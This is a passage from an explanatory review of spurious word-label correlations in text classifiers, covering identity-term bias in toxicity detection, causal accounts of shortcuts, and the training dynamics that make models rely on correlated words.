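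*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data that differs from their training data, made CivilComments a standard test. It groups comments by whether they are toxic and which of eight identities they mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. This makes 16 groups, and a comment can belong to several or none. The commenter's own identity doesn't affect the grouping. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

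With standard training, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly but only 56.0% in its worst group. Toxic comments are rare, and the model missed many of them. Its accuracy on toxic comments that mentioned other religions, for example, was 57.4%. The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy therefore partly reflects missed toxic comments, although it is often taken as a measure of how many harmless comments a model flags.

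False alarms are easier to see in a model that *WILDS* trained to balance its errors on toxic and non-toxic comments. The toxic shares below come from the group sizes in the test data, and the training data have similar proportions.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share (%) | Non-toxic comments flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5 | 27.8 |
| White | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| LGBTQ | 27.5 | 24.0 |
| Muslim | 23.3 | 19.3 |
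| Male | 15.4 | 11.6 |
| Other religions | 14.9 | 12.6 |
| Female | 13.8 | 10.0 |
| Christian | 9.4 | 7.4 |

The two columns follow almost the same order. The more often comments about a group are toxic, the more often the model flags harmless comments about that group. The figure for White people is nearly as high as that for Black people, perhaps partly because many comments mention both.

The pattern is consistent with the model having learned the correlation, but it doesn't prove that identity words cause the false alarms. Harmless comments about race may come from heated arguments, and raters may disagree about them more often. *WILDS* notes that some groups may simply be harder to classify.

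Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective API, Google's public toxicity classifier, on about 77,000 simple sentences built from templates. The sentences used 50 identity terms in both toxic and non-toxic statements. A non-toxic sentence containing "homosexual" was correctly scored as less toxic than a toxic sentence containing other identity terms in only 43% of comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 57% for "gay", 67% for "lesbian" and almost 100% for "straight".

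The classifier could still recognise insults. When a toxic and a non-toxic sentence both contained "homosexual", it scored the toxic one higher 98% of the time. The word had raised the scores of both kinds of sentence. After the developers added non-toxic comments containing such words to the training data for a later version, the 43% figure rose to 91%. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the training data was a major cause.

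Among real comments, the early version was most biased on those under 100 characters, where the training data was most imbalanced. Short comments also have fewer other words to offset the identity term.

### Three routes to a correlation

A neutral word can become correlated with a label in at least three ways. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) draws each as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from A to B means that A influences B. The paper builds on *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which discussed common causes and selection. In the diagrams below, a "feature" is an underlying property of the text, such as its topic, that leads the writer to use the word.

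| Route | Diagram |
|---|---|
| The label produces the word | label → feature → word |
| A common cause produces both | label ← common cause → feature → word |
| Selection links them | label → inclusion in the dataset ← feature → word |

A word can be associated with a label because the writer knew the label and chose words to fit it. The two can also be associated because they share a cause, even if neither influences the other. Veitch and colleagues suggest, for example, that fans of romantic comedies may rate all films higher than horror fans do. Words typical of romantic comedies would then appear more often in reviews with high ratings, because a reviewer's taste affects both which films they review and how generously they rate them.

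Selection can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the full population. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. Suppose half the films in each genre are good. The dataset might include 20 horror films, all good, and 80 romantic comedies, 40 of them good. The word "zombie" would then predict a positive review in the dataset, even though it doesn't predict sentiment across all films.

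Grunenwald and colleagues created all three kinds of correlation in three datasets. For the label route, they inserted a code word, such as "pine" or "ash", that usually matched the label before common words like "the" and "of". For the common-cause route, a coin flip influenced both the label and an inserted feature. For selection, they kept mostly examples in which an existing feature matched the label. They trained the classifiers in the standard way, then reversed the correlation in the test data.

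| Route | Book reviews (%) | News topics (%) | Film genres (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the word | 81.4 → 11.7 | 81.0 → 41.7 | 81.2 → 14.7 |
| Common cause | 86.9 → 50.1 | 86.2 → 24.4 | 74.0 → 62.2 |
| Selection | 84.3 → 54.4 | 92.6 → 75.6 | 79.4 → 20.9 |

Each cell gives accuracy before and after the reversal. Accuracy fell in all nine cases, so standard training picked up the correlation whatever its origin. The results don't show which route is most harmful, because the correlations differed in strength and form. The researchers trained only a final layer on top of a fixed DistilBERT, and a fully fine-tuned model may behave differently.

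They ran a more realistic test with actors' names, adding a name to only 5% of the training reviews. "Morgan Freeman" went mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. The standard model was 75.9% accurate on unaltered test reviews, 87.0% accurate when the researchers added the name that matched the label, and 57.4% accurate when they added the other name. The names may also have carried associations from pre-training, so the planted correlation may not explain the whole effect.

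### Placing the words

"Nobody" in SNLI fits the label route best, because workers were given the label before they wrote the sentence. Veitch and colleagues treat negation in MultiNLI the same way. But Gardner and colleagues model writers who reject some drafts, which is a form of selection and can produce exactly the same word counts. The counts therefore can't show which route is responsible, and the reason to favour the label route is what we know about how the workers did their job.

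For "Spielberg", the natural common cause is the film, which determines whether a reviewer has reason to mention him and also shapes the reviewer's opinion. The opinion may also help produce the name, since a critic who loved a film may be more inclined to credit its director. Or the dataset may favour Spielberg's successes, which would be a selection effect. Probably all three contribute, and nobody can tell from the reviews alone how much each matters.

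Identity words are the hardest to assign to one of the three routes. Wang and Culotta attribute the correlation to harassment, which suggests a common cause, since hostility towards a group leads a writer both to name the group and to be abusive. Borkan and colleagues say the correlation could come from the make-up of the forum's users, the biases of the raters, or the way researchers chose which comments to label, but they don't choose between these. The choice of comments is a case of selection, but rater bias fits none of the three routes. If raters judge a comment more harshly when it mentions gay people, the word itself changes the label. The correlation is then causal, but most people would still want a classifier to ignore it.

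The choice of diagram also affects what a good classifier should do. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually invariant if changing the irrelevant feature, and any text that depends on it, would not change the prediction. They then work out what this implies for ordinary data, which lacks the changed versions. If the label influences the text, predictions should be unrelated to the feature among examples with the same label. A toxicity classifier would then have to flag the same share of harmless comments whether or not they mention gay people, and likewise for toxic comments.

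If the text influences the label and the correlation comes from a common cause, predictions should instead be unrelated to the feature across all examples. The classifier would then have to flag comments that mention gay people at the same rate as other comments. A classifier that matched the raters perfectly would fail this requirement, because they found 28.4% of comments that mention gay people toxic, compared with 8.0% of comments overall.

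Either diagram is defensible for toxicity. Raters read a comment before judging it, so the text influences the label. But if the label stands for the writer's hostility, the hostility came before the text and shaped it. The 16 groups in *WILDS* fit the second diagram, since they allow accuracy to be compared separately for toxic and non-toxic comments.

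## Which word-label correlations count as spurious

Researchers agree that a film-review classifier should not rely on the word "Spielberg", but they disagree about whether classifiers should rely on "amazing" in a review, or on "not" and "nobody" in an inference problem. These last three words predict labels in real datasets.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal link that arises from coincidence or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine learning researchers often depart from this definition and judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as whether it helps with the task or conflicts with a goal like fairness. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe similarly loose usage in research on text. Some researchers call a correlation spurious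 if it exists for no apparent reason. "Spielberg" seems to meet that definition, but "not" is debatable. Others call a correlation spurious if it fails to hold in new contexts. By that standard, even "amazing" might count, because negation and sarcasm can reverse its meaning.

### No single word should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With K possible labels, this means that for every word and every label:

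P(label | word) = 1/K

Half of the reviews containing any given word should then be positive, and a third of the NLI pairs containing it should have each label. Gardner and colleagues' model of biased writers, described earlier, starts from data that meets this condition. They argue that all language-understanding tasks are competency problems and that any correlation between a single word and a label is therefore spurious, including the correlations for all four words.

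Their reason is that the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" usually accompanies praise in real reviews and that using this fact helps classify reviews accurately. They call the word "a red herring" only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

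This concession settles much of the dispute over "amazing". A company that sorts customer reviews has no reason to make its classifier ignore the word, though someone testing whether models understand "hardly amazing" has good reason to balance it across labels. The competency condition works better as a rule for designing such tests than as a definition of what a classifier does wrong.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the argument about context but show that it doesn't stop at single words. They give a toy training set:

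| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model can still classify every example correctly by memorising the word pairs, and it would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Word pairs can therefore be shortcuts too. But if each pair also had to occur equally often with both labels, "very good" would be negative half the time and a model could learn nothing from the set. More generally, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes everything a model could learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep the useful information.

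Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a balance is desirable. Readers often lack context and fall back on what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model needs similar defaults, although these can mislead it. They gave a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the model was 99.99% confident that it was positive. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have a model decline to answer in such cases than unlearn the usual meaning of "great". They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they see good reason to keep a model from learning at all.

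### Predicting the label and changing it

Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Both words are informative because they predict the label, but the label is invariant only to "pizza", because changing that word would not change the label.

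Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that these properties are independent. Each sentence names a food, followed by "was" or "wasn't" and an adjective, and half of the sentences are positive. In a simplified version with only pizza and sushi, a number α between −1 and 1 controls how much the writers prefer pizza:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

If α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, but changing the food never changes the label. "Spielberg" is the same kind of word as "pizza." A classifier that relies on either word risks errors because α depends on who is writing, and other reviewers may prefer sushi. The meaning of "amazing" is much less likely to change.

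In this grammar, a writer can express praise as "was amazing" or "wasn't disappointing", and criticism as "was disappointing" or "wasn't amazing". Let a be the share of positive sentences without negation, and b the share of negative sentences without negation. Then:

P(positive | "wasn't") = (1 − a)/(2 − a − b)

P(positive | praising adjective) = a/(1 + a − b)

| a | b | Positive share with "wasn't" (%) | Positive share with a praising adjective (%) |
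|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 20 | 83 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |

Only the last row meets the competency condition for both kinds of word. To meet it, reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was amazing", which is unlikely. Real text will therefore almost always violate the condition, even if nobody involved is biased in any ordinary sense. Even in the last row, where neither kind of word predicts the label on its own, removing the negation from a sentence reverses its label.

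Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is worth removing when the word helps predict the label but changing the word doesn't change the correct label. "Spielberg" meets both conditions, while "amazing", "not" and "nobody" don't, because changing them can change the correct label. Word counts alone can't identify which correlations to remove, since someone has to know which words should matter for the task.

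Much of the research on shortcuts began with the discovery that negation predicts contradiction in NLI, yet neither of Eisenstein's properties separates "not" from "amazing". As a possible way to separate them, Eisenstein suggests looking across tasks and preferring models in which each word directly informs only a few kinds of label. That might favour linking sentiment to "amazing" rather than to "not".

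### Necessary but not sufficient

A word's meaning may explain only part of its correlation with a label. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation predicts contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, say the correlation arises both because negation does affect the label and because crowdworkers tended to negate the premise when they needed a contradiction.

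To separate words like "not" from words like "Spielberg", Joshi and colleagues use two quantities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity concerns texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the probability that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it.
- The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the probability that adding the word would produce the label.

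Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as 1 minus its sufficiency. Since context can change the effect of almost any word, nearly every word is slightly spurious by this definition. They admit this may be too strict, and in practice they would treat a word with high sufficiency as genuine. They divide the remaining words into irrelevant words, which have low necessity, and necessary words, which have high necessity.

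The word "Spielberg" is irrelevant to a positive label, except in unusual sentences that use his work as a standard of quality. Negation is necessary for deciding how a sentence relates to a premise, but it isn't sufficient. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a talk by one of the three researchers, illustrates this with the premise "I love dogs". "I don't love dogs" contradicts it, "I don't love cats" is neutral, and "I don't fear dogs" is entailed.

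Simple logic gives rough values of necessity and sufficiency for negation. If a premise contradicts "The differential will not grow", it supports "The differential will grow", so removing "not" changes the label and necessity is close to 1. Adding "not" turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction but leaves a neutral one neutral, because a premise that leaves a claim open also leaves its denial open. If entailed and neutral hypotheses are equally common, sufficiency is about 0.5. The values for "nobody" should be similar. All these values apply only when the negation covers the whole claim. As Joshi and colleagues note, the premise "The woman was happy" contradicts a hypothesis in which she angrily remarks "This will not work!", and would still contradict it without the "not".

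So a neutral word can still be relevant. The meaning of "nobody" doesn't favour any of the three labels, but a classifier that ignored the word would often be wrong.

"Amazing" comes closest to being sufficient, at least in short texts. Adding it to a one-line review usually makes the review positive, but a page of complaints would still be negative.

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether the same remedies work for irrelevant and necessary features. Their irrelevant feature was "!!" added to hypotheses in MultiNLI, and their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of a hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. They balanced the data so that neither feature predicted the label, trained RoBERTa on one group of examples (such as those with high overlap) and tested it on the other.

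Accuracy was about the same in both groups for "!!". But a model trained on examples with high word overlap did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. Recognizing a high-overlap entailment may require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same thing, while recognizing a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

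They also tried to erase each feature from the model's internal vectors by repeatedly removing the directions from which a simple classifier could detect it. Erasing "!!" hardly affected accuracy on the task. Erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap examples that were not entailments, which the remedy should help most. These experiments involved a planted punctuation mark and a relation between two sentences, so applying the results to "not" requires some extrapolation. The reasoning still applies, because a model has to represent "not" in order to represent "not good".

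The right test for a model also depends on the type of word. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. An invariance test is enough for "Spielberg", where a tester can swap the name and check that the prediction stays the same. Removing "not", however, should often change the prediction.

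Testing whether a model relies on a necessary feature alone requires keeping the feature and varying the context, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested BERT on two sets of high-overlap examples that were not entailments. It got 82.5% right on examples from MultiNLI but only 12.9% on HANS, a purpose-built test set that includes constructions rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive. The low score may be partly due to unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

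### Estimating necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues' definitions require someone to judge the label of every altered text, which is expensive. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two quantities from ordinary labelled data instead.

Methods like Wang and Culotta's, which score a word by its average causal effect on the label, can understate the effect of a genuine word. Removing "excellent" from "This movie is excellent and marvelous" leaves a positive sentence, so "excellent" seems to have little effect. In Kindle book reviews, positive words had an average effect of 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but only 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones. A detector that flags words with small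 effects could therefore wrongly flag a genuine word as spurious.

For a word that makes a positive label more likely, let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, given the same surrounding text. Cheng and colleagues' formulas then simplify to:

effect = p₁ − p₀

necessity = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

Invented numbers for "excellent" show how these behave:

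| Rest of the sentence | p₀ | p₁ | Effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Full of praise | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Both new scores, necessity and sufficiency, are the causal effect divided by another number. Sufficiency stays high, but necessity falls almost exactly as the effect does, because the sentence would probably have been positive without the word. Cheng and colleagues' objection to plain causal effects is therefore a good argument for using sufficiency but a weak one for using necessity.

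The formulas also assume that a word never pushes the label in opposite directions in different sentences. This is reasonable for "excellent" but false for "not", which makes "good" negative and "bad" positive. In sentences where a word works against its usual direction, the formulas give a negative value for a probability. This is unfortunate because a reliable estimate would be most useful for negation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem for "not", "never" and "hardly" but expect it to affect only a few sentences.

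They tested the scores on Wang and Culotta's hand-sorted words. Each method flagged as many words as people had marked spurious, and the table shows the percentage of flagged words that people had also marked. The last two columns show results for a word classifier like Wang and Culotta's that combined the scores with other information. The "random" column shows the percentage of all hand-sorted words that were marked spurious, which is the right baseline if the methods chose only from the hand-sorted words.

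| Dataset | Random | Effect | Necessity and sufficiency | Effect, with classifier | Necessity and sufficiency, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 34 | 34.8 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 46.1 |
| Kindle reviews | 54 | 44.5 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
| Wikipedia comments | 39 | 42.1 | 28.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 |
| Tweets | 62 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 73.6 | 75.0 |

Necessity and sufficiency beat plain effects on all four datasets when used with the classifier. But every method did worse than random choice on the Kindle reviews, and the best method on film reviews was wrong about more than half of the words it flagged. The scores are not yet reliable enough to be used for removing words without a person checking the choices.

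Cheng, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Text Embedding as Treatment* that methods which treat each word as simply present or absent generalise poorly to new words and are less robust for infrequent ones. Many directors' names would be new or infrequent.

### What to flag and what to leave alone

A detector that applied the competency condition literally would flag all four words and many others. Ravuru and Srivastava also define a spurious correlation by statistics alone, as any case where a label's probability given some attribute differs from its overall probability. That definition would include "amazing". However, they ask a language model to propose only patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, so their method depends on a judgement about the task before it counts anything.

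In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times higher when "never" is present, but this correlation doesn't show whether a model relies on the word. To find out, researchers can have a language model rewrite a sentence pair without "never" while keeping the relationship between the sentences the same. For example, "are never of any help" could become "are useless". The correct label stays the same, so if the model then gives contradiction a lower probability, this suggests that it was responding to "never" itself and not just to the meaning. Rewriting therefore allows an invariance test even for a word that can't be deleted without changing the meaning.

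If a detector flags "Spielberg", developers lose little by deleting the name or training the model to ignore it. A practical classifier should still use "amazing", though the training data should include sentences where negation or sarcasm reverses its meaning.

"Not" and "nobody" are worth flagging when they predict contradiction more strongly than their meaning justifies. The remedy has to keep them in the text and should add examples in which they occur with other labels, as Román Jaimes did by rewriting the premises. Equal counts across labels may not be enough, since Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a model also needs sufficient examples of rarer combinations, such as double negation, to learn how the word works in each.

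## Why training makes a model rely on a correlated word

Whether a model relies on a word depends on how well the rest of the text predicts the label. The model may therefore use a word that appears equally often with each label, or ignore one that appears more often with one label than another. This is easiest to show for the bag-of-words logistic model.

### When a word gets no weight

Take one word with weight w. Let xᵢ be 1 if training text i contains the word and 0 otherwise. Let yᵢ be 1 if the text is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let pᵢ be the model's probability that it is positive. The slope of the total cross-entropy loss with respect to w is:

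Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

At the lowest possible loss this slope is zero. Texts without the word contribute nothing to the sum, so:

sum of pᵢ over texts with the word = number of positive texts with the word

If 90 of the 100 training reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, the model's predicted probabilities of a positive label for those 100 reviews must add up to 90. The name gets zero weight only if the other words already produce that total. Suppose the other words give each review a probability of 0.8, for a total of 80. If their weights stay fixed, the name needs a weight of about 0.81 to raise each probability to 0.9.

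A word that appears equally often in positive and negative reviews can get a nonzero weight for the same reason. If 50 of the 100 reviews containing the word are positive, but the model would predict 60 from the other words in those reviews, training gives the word a negative weight.

The equation has no solution when all 100 reviews are positive, because the sigmoid never reaches 1. The name's weight then keeps growing as long as training continues.

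In BERT, the condition applies to the 768 numbers in the final vector. If some weighted sum of those numbers indicates whether the name is in the text, the condition holds for the name too. But the condition holds only roughly, because developers usually stop fine-tuning after a few passes through the data.

### Noisy or rare evidence

The other words in a review often don't account for the imbalance, because even words that express an opinion are unreliable evidence of the label. Reviewers use sarcasm, praise parts of films they disliked and give ratings that don't match their text. In such cases a correlated name improves predictions on the training distribution, so even an ideal learner would use it.

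*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) describes an image experiment in which a correlated feature predicted the training labels better than the intended one did. The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. The digit's colour matched the label in about 85% of training images, so when shape and colour pointed to different labels, the best guess was to follow the colour. A network with standard training scored 91.1% on the training images but 23.7% on test images where colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

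Words that express sentiment can also be rare in the training data. If "exquisite" occurs in three training reviews and "sumptuous" in none, a bag-of-words model learns little about the first and nothing about the second. A director's name that occurs in 100 reviews may then be the best available predictor.

The name doesn't have to be common for a model to rely on it, because the optimum condition involves only the texts that contain it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted actors' names in film reviews and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to classify them. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The model was 77% accurate on test reviews with their original names, but only 44% accurate when the researchers inserted the actor associated with the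 wrong label. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review altered this way.

An imperfect correlation also had an effect. When each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time, the wrong name lowered accuracy by 4 points.

### Penalties on large weights

Developers often add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, to keep a model from memorising its training data. A common version adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty can cause the model to put weight on a neutral word even when a genuine word would be enough to predict the label.

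Suppose "wonderful" and "Spielberg" always occur together in training, and their weights must add up to 2 in the logit. If "wonderful" gets all the weight, the sum of squared weights is 4. If each word gets a weight of 1, the sum is 2, so the penalty is smaller when the weight is split. A new review that contains "Spielberg" but not "wonderful" then gets a logit of 1 from the name, or a 73% probability of being positive if nothing else affects the logit.

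With the penalty, the optimum condition becomes:

number of positive texts with the word − sum of their pᵢ = λw

where the sum runs over all texts with the word. The left side can't be larger than the number of positive texts that contain the word. With λ = 10, a word that occurs in three texts can't get a weight above 0.3, however clear its meaning. The limit for a name that occurs in 90 positive reviews is 9. The penalty therefore restrains rare opinion words more than common names, which leaves more of the imbalance for the names to explain.

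Standard training can favour small weights even without an explicit penalty. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this preference can produce a shortcut even when one feature always gives the right answer. The researchers generated 1,000 training examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number was always +1 or −1 according to the label. Another was +10 or −10, and its sign matched the label 90% of the time. The remaining 298 were random noise.

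A logistic model could have classified everything correctly using only the first number. Standard training instead produced a model that was 100% accurate on the training data but less than 40% accurate on test data where the larger number matched the label only 10% of the time.

When features separate the labels perfectly, the loss has no minimum, because scaling up the weights always reduces it. The weights grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 in the right direction. A weight of 0.1 on the larger number contributes as much to the logit as a weight of 1 on the reliable number, but adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares instead of 1. The larger number is misleading in 10% of examples, and the model fits those by memorising their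 noise.

Puli and colleagues proved that for data of this kind, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature, with high probability. The proof assumes that the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, that there are enough noise features, and that the shortcut's scale is large enough. Unlike some earlier explanations, it doesn't assume that the model has more weights than training examples.

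The theorem applies only partly to text. In a bag-of-words model, a name's feature has no larger scale than an opinion word's, and no single feature of a review always gives the label. The memorised exceptions have a closer parallel in text, where a model can fit the ten negative Spielberg reviews by putting weight on whatever unusual words they contain while leaving the name's weight high.

Puli and colleagues also tried losses that discourage very large logits. On CivilComments, these raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. This fits their explanation, though such losses may also help for other reasons.

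### Easy features first

The order in which a model learns words also affects which ones it relies on. In the earlier training example, "wonderful" and "Spielberg" each gained 0.05 from a positive review because the model started at a probability of 0.5. Suppose "Spielberg" occurs in more reviews than "wonderful", so its weight grows faster, until the name alone gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The error on a positive review containing both words is then 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the next step adds only 0.005 to the weight of "wonderful". *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, because frequent features reduce the error and so leave little gradient to update the weights of rarer ones.

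In a logistic model with a finite optimum, starvation only delays learning, because training eventually reaches the loss's single minimum whichever word it learns first. Starvation matters if training stops early, or if the model is a network in which the order of learning affects the result.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that one feature can also suppress another at the end of training. They treat a very wide network as a linear function of its weights, and assume two labels, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and two features that overlap across the examples. Then making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. These features are mathematical directions in the network's initial response to the data and may not correspond to words. The experiments used images and artificial points. Puli and colleagues point out that their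 own linear example violates one of the theorem's assumptions, so starvation as the theorem defines it doesn't explain every shortcut.

A related idea is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler the fewer straight cuts it needs to separate the labels. Shah and colleagues consider data in which either of two features predicts the label perfectly. One feature needs a single cut, while the other needs two because one label occupies a middle band and the other label lies on both sides of it. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with hinge loss, relies almost entirely on the single-cut feature.

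They also trained networks on data with a simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex ones that each predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on ordinary test data, and scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks trained without the simple feature scored 100%, so they could learn the complex ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a more general definition and proof, also for networks with one hidden layer.

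None of this work used text. In text, the closest equivalent to a simple feature is the presence of a word, which a single weight can capture. Recognising "wasn't disappointing" as praise requires combining two words that each suggest criticism on their own. Simplicity bias might therefore explain why a model relies on "Spielberg" instead of learning how negation works. It doesn't explain why a model would use "Spielberg" when "enjoyable" is also there, because the presence of either word is an equally simple feature. Noise, rarity and regularisation explain that case better.

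There is some direct evidence from text that models learn correlated words early. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, studied a Chinese dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They looked for words that occurred at least three times and had the same label in at least 80% of cases. For example, a word meaning "handy" appeared in 35 pairs, 33 of which were labelled "same meaning". About 41% of the training pairs contained at least one of these correlated words. The training loss of BERT and two similar models fell faster than with a random order when these pairs were presented first, and fell more slowly at first when they were presented last.

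This shows that the pairs are easier to learn, but the words may not be the only reason. With two equally common labels, a word that occurs three times has a one-in-four chance of getting the same label every time, so many of these words may appear with only one label by chance.

### What fine-tuning does to a word's vector

Learning a shortcut can change how a transformer represents the correlated word. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines this by comparing a word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning.

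Researchers filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every training review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. They also filtered online comments so that every training comment with "people" was toxic. After fine-tuning RoBERTa on these texts, they fed it each word in its vocabulary on its own and averaged the vectors from the last layer. They defined a word's neighbours as the words whose vectors point in the most similar directions.

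| Word | Some neighbours before | Some neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| book | store, material, library | perfect, remarkable, benefited |
| people | women, person, group | idiots, stupidity, coward |

To measure the shift, Chew and colleagues took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and its 100 nearest afterwards. They gave both lists to a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data, paired the neighbours by rank, and averaged the difference between the probabilities in each pair:

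score = (1/100) · Σ |f(neighbour i before) − f(neighbour i after)|

Here f is the reference classifier's probability of one of the two labels. In percentage points, "movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on the unfiltered ones. "People" scored 28.72 after filtered training and 2.79 after unfiltered training. "Film", which the researchers had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases, even though it means almost the same as "movie".

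The change coincided with a large loss of accuracy. The model trained on filtered reviews scored 95.7% on test reviews filtered the same way, but 53.3% on unfiltered reviews that contained "book" or "movie". A model trained on unfiltered data scored 95.6% on those same reviews.

The same thing happened to words that correlate naturally with a label. In SST2, a set of film-review sentences, 92% of the training sentences containing "spielberg" are positive. The word's neighbours included "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "goldberg" before fine-tuning, and "exquisite", "important" and "remarkable" afterwards.

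I think this misplacement, which Chew and colleagues see as the main problem, is partly just another measure of the model's reliance on a word. The last layer is trained to separate the labels, so any word that the model uses as evidence for "positive" is likely to end up near other such words. One of their tests suggests that moving the word vectors adds to the harm. When they froze RoBERTa and trained only the final weights, accuracy on the unfiltered reviews was 77.3% instead of 53.3%. That is still well below the 89.5% that the frozen model scored on filtered reviews, so it had learned some of the shortcut without moving any vectors.

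Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect of an actor's name through GPT-2 by replacing parts of its internal calculations. They found that the first layer adds information at the name's position. A few attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) in the last two layers then move that information to the position where the model gives its answer, where it directly makes one label more likely.

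To check this, the researchers ran the model on positive reviews with a random name, but replaced this route's values with those it had produced for the "negative" actor. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the reviews contained the actor's name. This route therefore accounts for more than half of the name's effect on those reviews.

### What pre-training changes

Pre-training should help a model use genuine evidence that is rare in the labelled data. A model that has learned from other text that "exquisite" resembles "excellent" can treat "exquisite" as praise even if few or no labelled reviews contain it. But pre-training doesn't teach a model which correlations the task requires it to ignore.

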